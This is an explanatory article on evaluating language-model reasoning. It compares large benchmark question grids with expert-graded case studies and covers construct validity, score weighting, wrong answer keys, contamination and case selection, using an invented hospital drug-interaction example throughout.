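# Evaluating language-model reasoning with expert-reviewed case studies and large question grids

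## The two methods and the claims they are used to support

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to write replies to what people type. Developers, buyers and regulators want to know how well these models reason, meaning how well they work through intermediate steps from given information to a conclusion. Evaluators mainly use two methods. They ask the model many short questions and count the right answers, or they give it a few demanding problems and have experts in the field judge what it wrote.

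### One subject, tested twice

Consider an invented example in which a hospital wants to know whether a model can reason about drug interactions, where one medicine changes the effect of another. Its evaluation team first writes 600 short questions, 25 for each of the 24 combinations of six drug classes and four difficulty levels. This is a question grid, meaning a planned set of questions scored by a fixed rule. Most people in the field call this a benchmark. Each question, together with its answer key or scoring rule, is an item. Each combination, such as hard questions about blood thinners, is a cell. One item asks which of four antibiotics is the most dangerous for a patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and the key is clarithromycin. A computer compares the model's choices with the key and calculates the percentage of correct answers overall and for each cell.

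Then the team picks five patients. One is an 81-year-old woman with failing kidneys, nine medicines and a new chest infection, and the model has to write her treatment plan and give its reasons. Each patient is a case study, which is a single demanding problem or piece of work whose full answer is judged by people who know the field. Two specialists in clinical pharmacology read every line of the plans. They are expert graders, qualified to say whether an answer is correct and well reasoned. The team also shows the plans to ward nurses and patients, who are stakeholder graders. Stakeholder graders are people who would use the answer or be affected by it, whether or not they can check the pharmacology.

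The specialists can grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, the plan they would have made themselves. They can also use a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain or avoid and assigns points or levels. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has a five-level scale for whether each step of an answer has support. An answer gets a 1 if a fundamental error invalidates its conclusion, a 3 if it has one or two questionable inferences that leave the main conclusion standing, and a 4 if the evidence supports every clinically important inference. Two specialists using the same rubric may still disagree. Inter-rater agreement measures how often graders give the same answer the same grade, usually with a correction for matches expected by chance. When there are too many long answers for specialists to read, teams often use a model judge, a language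 model that grades other models' answers.

Elicitation covers everything the team does to get the model's best performance: the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computation. A model with access to a drug database may do much better than the same model without one, so a score means little unless the report gives these conditions. A grid can also become saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. This would happen if next year's best models all scored 98 or 99 per cent on the 600 questions.

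### A right answer and sound reasoning

The computer gives a model the same mark for choosing clarithromycin whatever its reason. The model might reason correctly that this antibiotic blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up and can damage muscle. It might instead choose clarithromycin because the two drugs' names often occur together in printed warnings, or because of a false belief that the drugs compete in the kidneys.

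*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) separates three ways of reaching a correct answer. It defines memorization as the near-exact retrieval of text the model was already exposed to, and comprehension as the use of learned associations that still hold when the wording changes. Reasoning, in the paper's terms, is a search in which the model moves through intermediate states, chooses each step based on the previous state, and stops when a condition that depends on the problem is met. Each state is *s*ₜ = *f*ₜ(*s*ₜ₋₁), and the search ends at the first step *k* for which *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1, where *x* is the problem and *H* is the test for being finished. One of the paper's examples of an item that needs no search is an exam question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has learned the term "appeal to ignorance" can answer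 at once, but the name is hard to work out without having learned it.

This definition is one of several, but it explains why many evaluators want to see the reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. A trace is invalid if its steps don't follow from one another. Even a valid trace is unfaithful if it has little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

How often a right answer comes with bad reasoning seems to depend on the subject and the model. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took competition problems with a definite final answer and had experienced competition mathematicians check the proofs in solutions that got that answer right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8 per cent of its final-answer accuracy when a valid proof was also required, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30 per cent. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which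 covers university-level mathematics, also reports many plausible-looking proofs with a few subtle, fatal gaps. In medicine, *MedGuideX* (2026) had physicians compare two models' explanations, without knowing which model wrote which, on 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly, and the physicians still saw a difference in quality.

However, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested ten models on real cases from a South African public hospital and found that scores for diagnosis and clinical reasoning were closely correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). A jury of three language models, calibrated against specialists, gave both scores, which may have raised the correlation. Even so, an evaluator in that hospital could have learned a good deal about the models' reasoning scores from their diagnosis scores,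 which are easier to produce.

This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides a test into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, the metric is an exact match with the answer key, and the claim is whatever evaluators then say about mathematical reasoning. The same analysis works for the hospital's five patients, where the task is to write a plan and the metric is a specialist's grade, which can be careful even if the task is a poor test of the ability being measured.

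### How both methods developed

Large exam-style question sets became a standard test of language models in the early 2020s. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, published MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions that students had gathered from practice exams and other free sources. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing and an estimated 89.8 or so for experts. BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks from a broad community of researchers, followed in 2022. Much later work used only its Hard subset of 23 tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), these were tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, with more than 100 examples each and simple scoring. Leading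 models reached about 88 per cent on MMLU by mid-2024 and had passed 90 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard by early 2025. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, then replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones, on which the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8 per cent. It is generally unknown whether such rises in scores come from better models or from test questions leaking into the training data, as *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) remarks in a survey of 52 reasoning benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued in its newsletter *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that by May 2026 benchmarks made of text-only questions that are easy to grade and that experts can answer within hours were obsolete.

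*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) was an early and much-discussed collection of cases. In it, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tried GPT-4 on new tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded that it showed a form of general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares the divided response to the report with psychologists' old dispute over whether human intelligence is one general ability. *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) warned researchers against seeing "sparks" where there are none, though its own experiments examined patterns inside models, not GPT-4's answers. Later case studies were more careful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collected cases from working scientists and recorded the human help and many of the failures. *Open-World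 Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommended ways to test agents, models that act over many steps with tools, on a few long real-world tasks. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' own authors grade the results. Evaluators have also begun to combine the two methods. Official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for the students, and Epoch AI has tried models on its own staff's work. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, expects future benchmarks to look "more like case studies".

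### Four kinds of claim

Evaluators use both methods to support claims about a model. Four kinds of claim are common, and evidence that is ample for one can be useless for another.

**The model can do this at least once.** One success is enough to support this claim if a competent person has checked it, the model could not have copied the answer, and the record shows what people contributed. Bubeck's own case in the GPT-5 collection is close to exemplary. A recent paper had proved that a standard optimization method has a certain desirable property for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* describes the function's smoothness. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro that paper and asked for a better bound. In under 18 minutes, it returned a proof for steps up to 1.5/*L*. A later version of the paper had already reached 1.75/*L*, the best possible bound, so Bubeck read through the reasoning trace to check that the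 model had not searched the web for it. He also checked the proof, found it quite different from the published one, and stated that this was the first paper he had tried.

The opposite claim, that a model cannot do something, is much harder to support, because an evaluator who stops after one failed attempt may record an inability the model doesn't have. In the same collection, the physicist Alexandru Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. It wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a new session, he first gave it a simpler version of the problem in flat space, then repeated his original question word for word, and it answered correctly.

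**The model does this at a certain rate.** This claim needs a defined range of tasks, a fair sample from it, fixed elicitation and enough attempts to give a margin of error. If the model gets 480 of the 600 drug questions right, the hospital can report 80 per cent, give or take about three points, provided the questions represent the ones its doctors ask. The figure is still ambiguous, because the model may be reliably right on 480 questions and reliably wrong on the rest, or it may get every question right four times in five. Only repeated attempts at each question can distinguish the two.

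A model with a low success rate can still succeed at least once if it is given enough attempts. If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues point out that large samples are needed only for measuring average performance, and recommend that anyone who reports a best case also report, where feasible, a success rate per dollar or over a stated number of attempts.

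**The model does this better than another model.** Both models have to face the same tasks under comparable conditions, and the difference between their results has to be larger than a rerun or a different choice of tasks would produce. Comparable conditions are hard to arrange. Bassett and colleagues gave all ten models the same prompt and patient records, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first, but they had set only that model to high reasoning effort and ran the others on default settings. Anthropic's models accepted at most 100 images per case, so they returned a diagnosis for only about 65 per cent of patients. The analysis treated the rest as missing data. Counting them as failures would also have been defensible, and would have lowered those models' scores considerably. Since all ten average scores lay within 15 per cent of one another, choices like these could affect the ranking. Comparing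 models is even harder with only a few long runs. Kapoor and colleagues accept that evaluations of their kind cannot cleanly rank models, because one model's results may vary more from run to run than two models differ.

A pattern in the scores can suggest why a model succeeds or fails but seldom proves it. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were science and mathematics subjects heavy in calculation. The model could spell out the acronym for the order of arithmetical operations, yet it completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. They speculated that GPT-3 picked up facts more readily than procedures. That fits the scores, but GPT-3 may also have done badly because the test made it choose a letter immediately, with no room for working.

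To decide between such explanations, the evaluator has to change only the suspected cause. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, does this by measuring performance on a task three times: unaltered, with the knowledge or sub-results it depends on correctly supplied, and with false ones supplied. The hospital could do much the same by repeating its interaction questions with a line stating which enzyme breaks down each drug. A large rise in the score would suggest that the model lacked this knowledge, whereas if the score didn't change, the problem would more likely be in the model's inference.

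Case studies can also support claims about causes if someone tests the rival explanations. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents completed all the engineering but made little progress on the research questions. The team identified five recurring failures in the logs, including poor judgement of what is publishable and a reluctance to abandon dead ends. The software around the model might have caused these failures, so the team repeated one of the two projects with a different model in its own native software. Nearly all the failures recurred. This makes a software fault a much less likely explanation, but both runs had the same time limit and budget, so those limits could still have caused the failures.

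## Building a question grid

The developer of a question grid has to define the ability, choose the dimensions, decide how many items go in each cell, obtain the items, fix the answer format, write and check the keys, run a pilot, and keep the items out of training data. The broadest evidence on how developers handle these steps is Bean and colleagues' November 2025 review of 445 benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened those for relevance, leaving 522. Next, 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each. When a second reviewer repeated the work on 46 papers, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52, so the review's percentages are approximate. The review also omits benchmarks that companies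 released without peer review.

### Defining the ability and choosing the dimensions

About 78 per cent of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The hospital's phrase "reasoning about drug interactions" could also be contested, because it could mean remembering which enzyme breaks down each drug, working out what happens when one drug blocks another's enzyme, or both. If every item needs both, the hospital can't tell from a low score which is missing. Bean and colleagues advise developers to write down what the definition excludes, measure its parts separately, and control for skills that aren't part of the ability. In GSM8K, for example, a model can lose marks through arithmetic slips, so the reviewers suggest letting it answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 − 5, which the scoring program then works out.

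The grid's dimensions determine which comparisons it can support, and they should vary independently. If all the hospital's hard items described patients on nine medicines and all its easy items described patients on two, nobody could tell whether a model struggled with the pharmacology or with long lists of medicines.

Difficulty is hard to label. A developer can ask experts to rate it, use the share of people who answer correctly, or count something, such as the number of steps in a solution. Counting is objective, but the count may not match how hard the questions are for models. In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) tested 32 models on nine calculi, which are formal systems for reasoning about space and time without numbers. Each calculus has a fixed list of relations. The smallest has three, for whether one moment is earlier than, the same as or later than another. The largest, INDU,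 has 25, for the order and relative length of two stretches of time. Yet the models did worst on RCC-22, which has 22 relations between regions that may be hollowed or dented. They also did better on a 13-relation calculus for time intervals than on an 8-relation one for regions. Labelling difficulty by the number of relations would therefore have put several of these calculi in the wrong order.

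### Deciding how many items go in each cell

Suppose a grid has 200 easy items, 50 medium and 50 hard. Model A gets 90 per cent of the easy items right, 60 per cent of the medium and 20 per cent of the hard. That makes 180 + 30 + 10 = 220 right answers out of 300, or 73.3 per cent. If the three levels count equally, the same answers give (90 + 60 + 20) / 3 = 56.7 per cent. Model B does worse on the easy items and better on the rest, and which model ranks higher depends on which average is used.

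| | Easy (200 items) | Medium (50) | Hard (50) | Average over items | Average over levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 20% | 73.3% | 56.7% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 40% | 71.7% | 63.3% |

Any such headline score has the form *S* = Σ *w*꜀*p*꜀, where *p*꜀ is the accuracy in cell *c* and the weights *w*꜀ add up to 1. Averaging over items sets each weight to the cell's share of the items, so the score depends on how many questions the developer found or could afford for each cell, which is rarely a good reason to count one cell more than another.

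QSTRBench, for example, has two questions for each relation in a calculus. One is about the converse (if *x* is inside *y*, how is *y* related to *x*?), and the other is about conceptual neighbours, the relations that can come next if the things gradually move or change shape. For every pair of relations, it also has a composition question, which asks how *x* can be related to *z*, given how *x* is related to *y* and *y* to *z*. A calculus with *n* relations has *n* converse questions, *n* neighbour questions and *n*² composition questions. The nine calculi together have 102 converse, 102 neighbour and 1,602 composition questions, so compositions are 89 per cent of the 1,806 items. The smallest calculus has 15 items and INDU has 675.

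The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, answered 92 per cent of the items correctly. Cohn and Blackwell's error counts can also be used to calculate other averages. If the nine calculi count equally, the score rises to about 95.5 per cent, because RCC-22, the only calculus on which the model did poorly, counts for one ninth of the score instead of 29 per cent. If the three kinds of question count equally, the score falls to about 85 per cent, because the model answered only about 61 per cent of the neighbour questions correctly. The gap between these two averages is about ten points, compared with the three points gained by raising the model's reasoning effort from default to high. Cohn and Blackwell chose the average over items for its simplicity and mention both alternatives.

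Any of these averages can be valid, depending on the claim, so the developer should choose the weights to suit it before seeing any results. If the hospital wants to know how often a model will be right on its wards, the weights should match the mix of questions its doctors ask. The number of items in each cell doesn't have to match the weights. The hospital can write 25 items for a rare but dangerous combination to learn about it, and still give that cell a small weight. Even with 25 items, one answer moves the cell's score by four percentage points, and the margin of error is much wider.

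### Obtaining the items

Developers often combine sources of items. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 43 per cent of the benchmarks included new handwritten items, 43 per cent reused items from earlier benchmarks, 38 per cent took items from human exams and other existing material, and 31 per cent included some items generated by a language model. Only 17 per cent used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks, and 12 per cent relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query for someone's request, and many used artificial tasks instead.

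Exam questions are easy to collect, and someone has usually checked them, but they were written for people. The reviewers give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward numbers.

Experts can write harder and fresher items. The largest effort of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised. Epoch AI describes it as 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects from nearly 1,000 experts, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, gives the saturation of tests like MMLU as the motive. Phan, Gatti and colleagues explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that the organisers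 tried each submission on leading models and rejected questions that the models could answer. This makes the test hard, but it also rewards contributors for any question that models get "wrong", including one whose official answer is mistaken.

The rule for selecting questions also limits what the score means. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a grid of 544 prompts in 20 subcategories to test how reliably models do things that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They chose the original prompts for simplicity, relatability and "shock value", meaning that failure by a leading model would be surprising. The top five models answer 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try. The remaining 2 to 4 per cent does not estimate how often these models fail at easy questions in general, because the selection favoured questions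 that would be surprising for a model to fail.

A developer can produce many questions from a template, which is a question with blanks that a program fills with new values and then solves. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates problems for 44 tasks this way, from adding up lists to Sudoku and graph colouring, and raises the difficulty by making the problem bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, *n* disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255. At roughly 12 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per move, the answer takes about 3,060 tokens. *BeyondBench* caps the puzzle's size so that the answer fits within the model's token limit, since a model could otherwise fail simply because it ran out of room. A larger puzzle of this kind mostly requires more steps of the same procedure, so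 a developer who wants to measure how well models discover a method will need other questions.

### Fixing the answer format

A fixed scoring rule requires answers that a program can read. Multiple choice is the easiest to score, but a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. A common adjustment for guessing is (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), where *p* is the accuracy and *g* the guessing rate, so 40 per cent on four-option items becomes 20 per cent. Short answers, such as a number or a name, are much harder to guess. In QSTRBench, the answer to a composition question is a set of relations. A calculus with eight relations allows 2⁸ − 1 = 255 sets, so a blind guess is almost never right.

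The scoring rule must then define what counts as a match. Over 81 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching, and 41 per cent used nothing else. About 17 per cent used a model judge, and 13 per cent used human ratings. Exact matching can reject a right answer because of its wording. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a benchmark that marked "5 dollars" wrong because the key had "$5". Epoch AI avoids most of this problem in FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, by requiring each answer to be a short Python program that returns a number or another mathematical object.

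Designers also choose whether to give partial credit. Cohn and Blackwell give none, so an answer set with one extra relation scores zero. They used a more lenient measure in earlier work but now consider it too generous, because dedicated software answers every such question perfectly.

Strict formats can also test whether a model follows instructions instead of how well it reasons. Epoch AI warns that they can push a model's score below the guessing rate. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that the scoring program couldn't read the answers of a small model, GPT-5 nano, to 154 of the 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images in MMStar. The model's score could change by several points depending on whether an evaluator counts these answers as wrong or leaves them out. The developer should decide this in advance, and allow a retry if the ability being tested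 has nothing to do with formatting.

### Writing and checking the keys

When a question's answer key is wrong, a correct answer loses the mark. If 5 per cent of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95 per cent. A model that scores 97 per cent has probably learned some of the errors or been lucky.

Expert authorship does not prevent this. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were correct. After a human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The hardest tier had errors in 19 of its 50 problems, a rate no higher than in the rest.

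The same has happened with other benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, were broken. Epoch AI has also begun to grade benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced four verdicts in *The Epoch Brief*, one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and said that too little information had been published about four more benchmarks for a verdict.

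Independent auditors of HLE reported ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, and explanations that contradicted the answers they were supposed to support. The organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists HLE-Diamond among its current tests and the original among its legacy ones. Scores on the two versions are not comparable because both the answer keys and the mix of questions have changed.

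Keeping only the questions that models fail makes wrong answer keys more common. For example, 50 of 1,000 candidate items might have wrong keys, and a model might fail all 50 along with 10 per cent of the 950 sound items. A developer who keeps only the failures then has 50 + 95 = 145 items, of which 34 per cent have wrong keys. With a better model that fails only 2 per cent of the sound items, 69 items remain and 72 per cent have wrong keys. If the model fails every item with a wrong key, the share of wrong keys among the kept items is *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*m*), where *e* is the original share of items with wrong keys and *m* is the share of sound items the model fails, so the share of wrong keys rises as the model fails fewer sound items.

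*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measures this effect on questions about images that ten people had answered. It treats a question's official answer, or key, as disputed if at most three of the ten gave it. By that standard, keys were disputed for 13 per cent of all the questions and 53 per cent of those that every model failed. One key was "photoshop", which only one person had given. The rate also depends heavily on the type of question. By a slightly looser standard, 0.2 per cent of keys were disputed for yes/no questions, 20 per cent for questions about numbers and 34 per cent for the rest. A disputed key isn't always wrong, but people building a grid need a good reason to mark models against an answer most people wouldn't give.

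Models can help find wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. The wrong keys affect only 1.2 per cent of the questions, but the undisputed ones may contain more errors.

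Agreement among models is still only a reason to check the answer key, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, every readable answer from the three models was the same and contradicted the key on 134 MMStar questions, or 8.9 per cent. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 26 or 27 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. A model that audits the keys may share these mistakes.

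Bad answer keys distort claims about rates, such as a model's accuracy, more than comparisons between models. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of medical questions in which Claude Opus 5.5 saw the question, the options and the key, but no other model's answer. It chose its own answer first and then judged the key. The audit flagged 125 of 612 questions as having a key that was wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. Removing them raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two or three points and hardly changed their ranking. Rankings can still change, though. In an example from Stanford HAI, one model rose to second place after a benchmark was updated. Formatting errors are especially likely to hurt some models more than others, because models differ in how they write their answers.

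Other developers could copy two features of the medical audit. First, it separates answer keys that were always wrong from those that new evidence has made outdated, which matters for the hospital because advice on drugs changes. Second, it included 60 questions on which every model's answer matched the key. If an auditor checks only the questions that models failed, corrections can only raise the scores, and wrong keys that happen to match the models' answers stay in the grid. The hospital should have a second pharmacologist answer every question without seeing the key, and a third settle any disagreements.

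Answer keys that come from a program are safer, but only for the answers the program produces. Srivastava and colleagues use solvers to list every valid solution to a problem and accept any of them, so a model isn't penalised for finding a different one from the developer's. Cohn and Blackwell describe their benchmark as correct by construction, which is convincing for the compositions because those keys come mainly from established reasoning software. However, they copied most of the neighbour keys from the literature and worked out one calculus themselves. The best model also did worst on the neighbour questions, so those would be the first to recheck.

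### Running a pilot

A pilot is a trial run with a few models and some qualified people. It shows whether the scoring program reads answers correctly, whether the difficulty levels come out in the intended order, and whether any cell is too easy or too hard to distinguish between test-takers. Researchers need the human results to judge what counts as a good score. Only 32 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with humans.

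The answers also help to locate flawed items. Stanford HAI describes work by Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong, who look for questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then explains what might be wrong with each question, and a person decides whether it is flawed. Across nine benchmarks, 84 per cent of the questions they flagged had demonstrable flaws. Developers should remove items because of such flaws, not because of the scores, since dropping the questions that the pilot model gets right makes the grid harder for that model than for other models.

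A good pilot should also include a baseline that cannot reason, such as a simple statistical classifier. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from the people around him. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for such cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from surface features of the question, mostly its words and word pairs. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed accuracy and *P*ₑ is the accuracy expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance-level accuracy and 1 for perfect prediction. It was above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and above 0.6 on two of those nine, which covered corporate lobbying and spatial inference.

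It is less clear whether language models use these cues. The same team compared models' accuracy on the questions the classifier had predicted correctly with their accuracy on the rest. They found moderate evidence that models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the predictable questions, and little or none for models from several other companies. The team acknowledges that the predictable questions may simply have been easier. Also, the classifier learned from hundreds or thousands of questions with their answer keys, while a language model given the benchmark for the first time would have to have learned the pattern elsewhere. The study is good evidence that the benchmarks were badly balanced, but weaker evidence about the models, all of which are now at least two years old.

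Later methods use language models to detect flawed questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) examines the probabilities that small models give to each option, and how these change when parts of the question are hidden. The flaws it lists include wrong keys, questions about "all" cases with answers that cover only some, and trivia that nobody could infer from the question. The method's flags are suggestions for a human reviewer, and they have had little validation so far, because only 9 of the 373 questions that also appear in an expert-checked set have known flaws.

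The hospital can do a simple version of this itself by showing a model the four antibiotics without the question and checking whether it still picks the keyed answer more than a quarter of the time. It can also try obvious rules, such as always choosing the longest option. In QSTRBench, the official guessing rate for converse questions is one in the number of relations, or 12.5 per cent for a calculus with eight. But a model can get 50 per cent in one such calculus with the simple rule of repeating the relation in the question, because four of the eight relations are their own converse. Cohn and Blackwell point this out, and the models they tested still did much better.

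### Keeping the items out of training data

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data. When researchers wrote new questions like those in GSM8K, scores dropped considerably, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. They recommend keeping some items back and adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets companies find the file and remove it from their training data. The canary works only if companies look for it and nobody copies the questions without it.

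A related problem is that models with web search can find answers during the test. For HLE, Scale AI used models with search to identify questions that might be easy to look up. People then checked these questions, removed the ones whose answers they could easily find, and replaced some of them from a reserve.

Generating new items for every test is the strongest defence against exact copies. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that if a task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems and the training data contain fewer than 10¹² of them, the chance that a given problem is among them is below one in a thousand. They count some tasks generously, since their worked examples for two of them, the *N*-queens chess puzzle and Boolean satisfiability, establish only that there are more than 10¹² problems, which is too few for this limit to follow. The calculation also covers only exact copies, and a model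 may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles. The developers regard what it learns from them as real algorithmic learning, which is reasonable if the claim is about carrying out known methods but much less so if it is about unfamiliar problems.

The main alternative is to keep the questions private. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems and reports scores on the private ones. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset, so the problems are not equally private for every company whose models are tested. Running a private question through a company's own service also reveals it to that company.

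Keeping questions secret also makes their answer keys harder to check. Outsiders could find errors in HLE because its questions were public, whereas FrontierMath's errors remained until its owner reviewed them. A partial release is a workable compromise. Kelly and colleagues publish about 20 per cent of their prompts, with a similar mix of types to the full set, and withhold the rest. The hospital could release five of its 600 questions from each cell, which would let other pharmacologists judge the quality of the keys while keeping 480 questions private.

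## Choosing and running case studies

The hospital's 600 questions can cover every combination of drug class and difficulty level. Five patients are too few to do that, so what the hospital learns from them depends largely on which five it picks. Drawing names at random from the ward list isn't a good way to choose, because if one patient in five is at risk of a dangerous interaction, the draw will include no such patients about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

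### Typical, extreme and critical cases

Social scientists face the same problem when they study a few countries, companies or towns in depth. In a 2008 article on case selection, the political scientists Jason Seawright and John Gerring describe several ways to choose cases. A typical case is one that existing knowledge predicts well. To find one, the researcher fits a statistical model to many cases and picks one with a small residual, the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. A deviant case has a large residual. An extreme case is far from the average on some characteristic, measured in standard deviations.

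The 81-year-old woman with nine medicines is an extreme case. Her treatment plan may expose mistakes that a simpler case never would, but a bad plan for her is weak evidence of how the model handles an ordinary patient with three or four medicines. The hospital needs a typical case to assess that. It can also use its grid to find a deviant case. If a model does well on every drug class except blood thinners, a case study of a patient on blood thinners can help show what goes wrong.

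In his 2006 article *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg discussed critical cases, whose results support conclusions about many other cases. In one of his examples, a clinic wanted to know whether people who worked with organic solvents suffered brain damage. It picked a workplace that followed all the safety rules instead of sampling workplaces of every kind. If workers fell ill even there, workers at less careful sites were probably at risk too. Evaluators can apply the same logic by choosing cases where a model is either very likely or very unlikely to succeed, because an unexpected result would support conclusions about many other cases.

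For the hospital, a likely success would be a case where the patient's only problem is the well-known interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin. If a model misses that interaction, doctors shouldn't trust it with the woman on nine medicines. An unlikely success would be a case where the patient takes a new drug with no published interaction data, so the model has to work out the risk from how the body breaks the drug down. If the model gets that right for the right reasons, it can probably handle many better-documented drugs.

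Both inferences assume that anyone who can manage the harder case can also manage the easier one. This is roughly true of pharmacologists but less reliable for language models. The models in QSTRBench did worse on a calculus with 22 relations than on one with 25, and even the best models fail some questions that most people find easy. The hospital should therefore include at least one case of each kind. It should also write down, before the run, why it chose each patient and what result it expects. Otherwise, someone can claim afterwards that a failed case was unusually hard.

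### What to fix before the run

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for claims about AI in mathematical research, which says roughly that some AI tools can do some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision, some success rate and some level of correctness and quality. People who argue about AI often fill in each "some" differently. An evaluator should settle the tools, tasks, expense and supervision before the run, so that only the success rate, correctness and quality are left to measure. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research* that evaluators should assess a specific version of the whole workflow, including the model's settings, the resources it used and every human intervention.

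Published evaluations often omit details of how they were run. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their runs. The eight papers about agents averaged 0.38, and none reported the cost of running the models. Ghaderi scored the papers alone and in one pass, so the average is rough, but the finding about missing costs is unlikely to be a scoring error.

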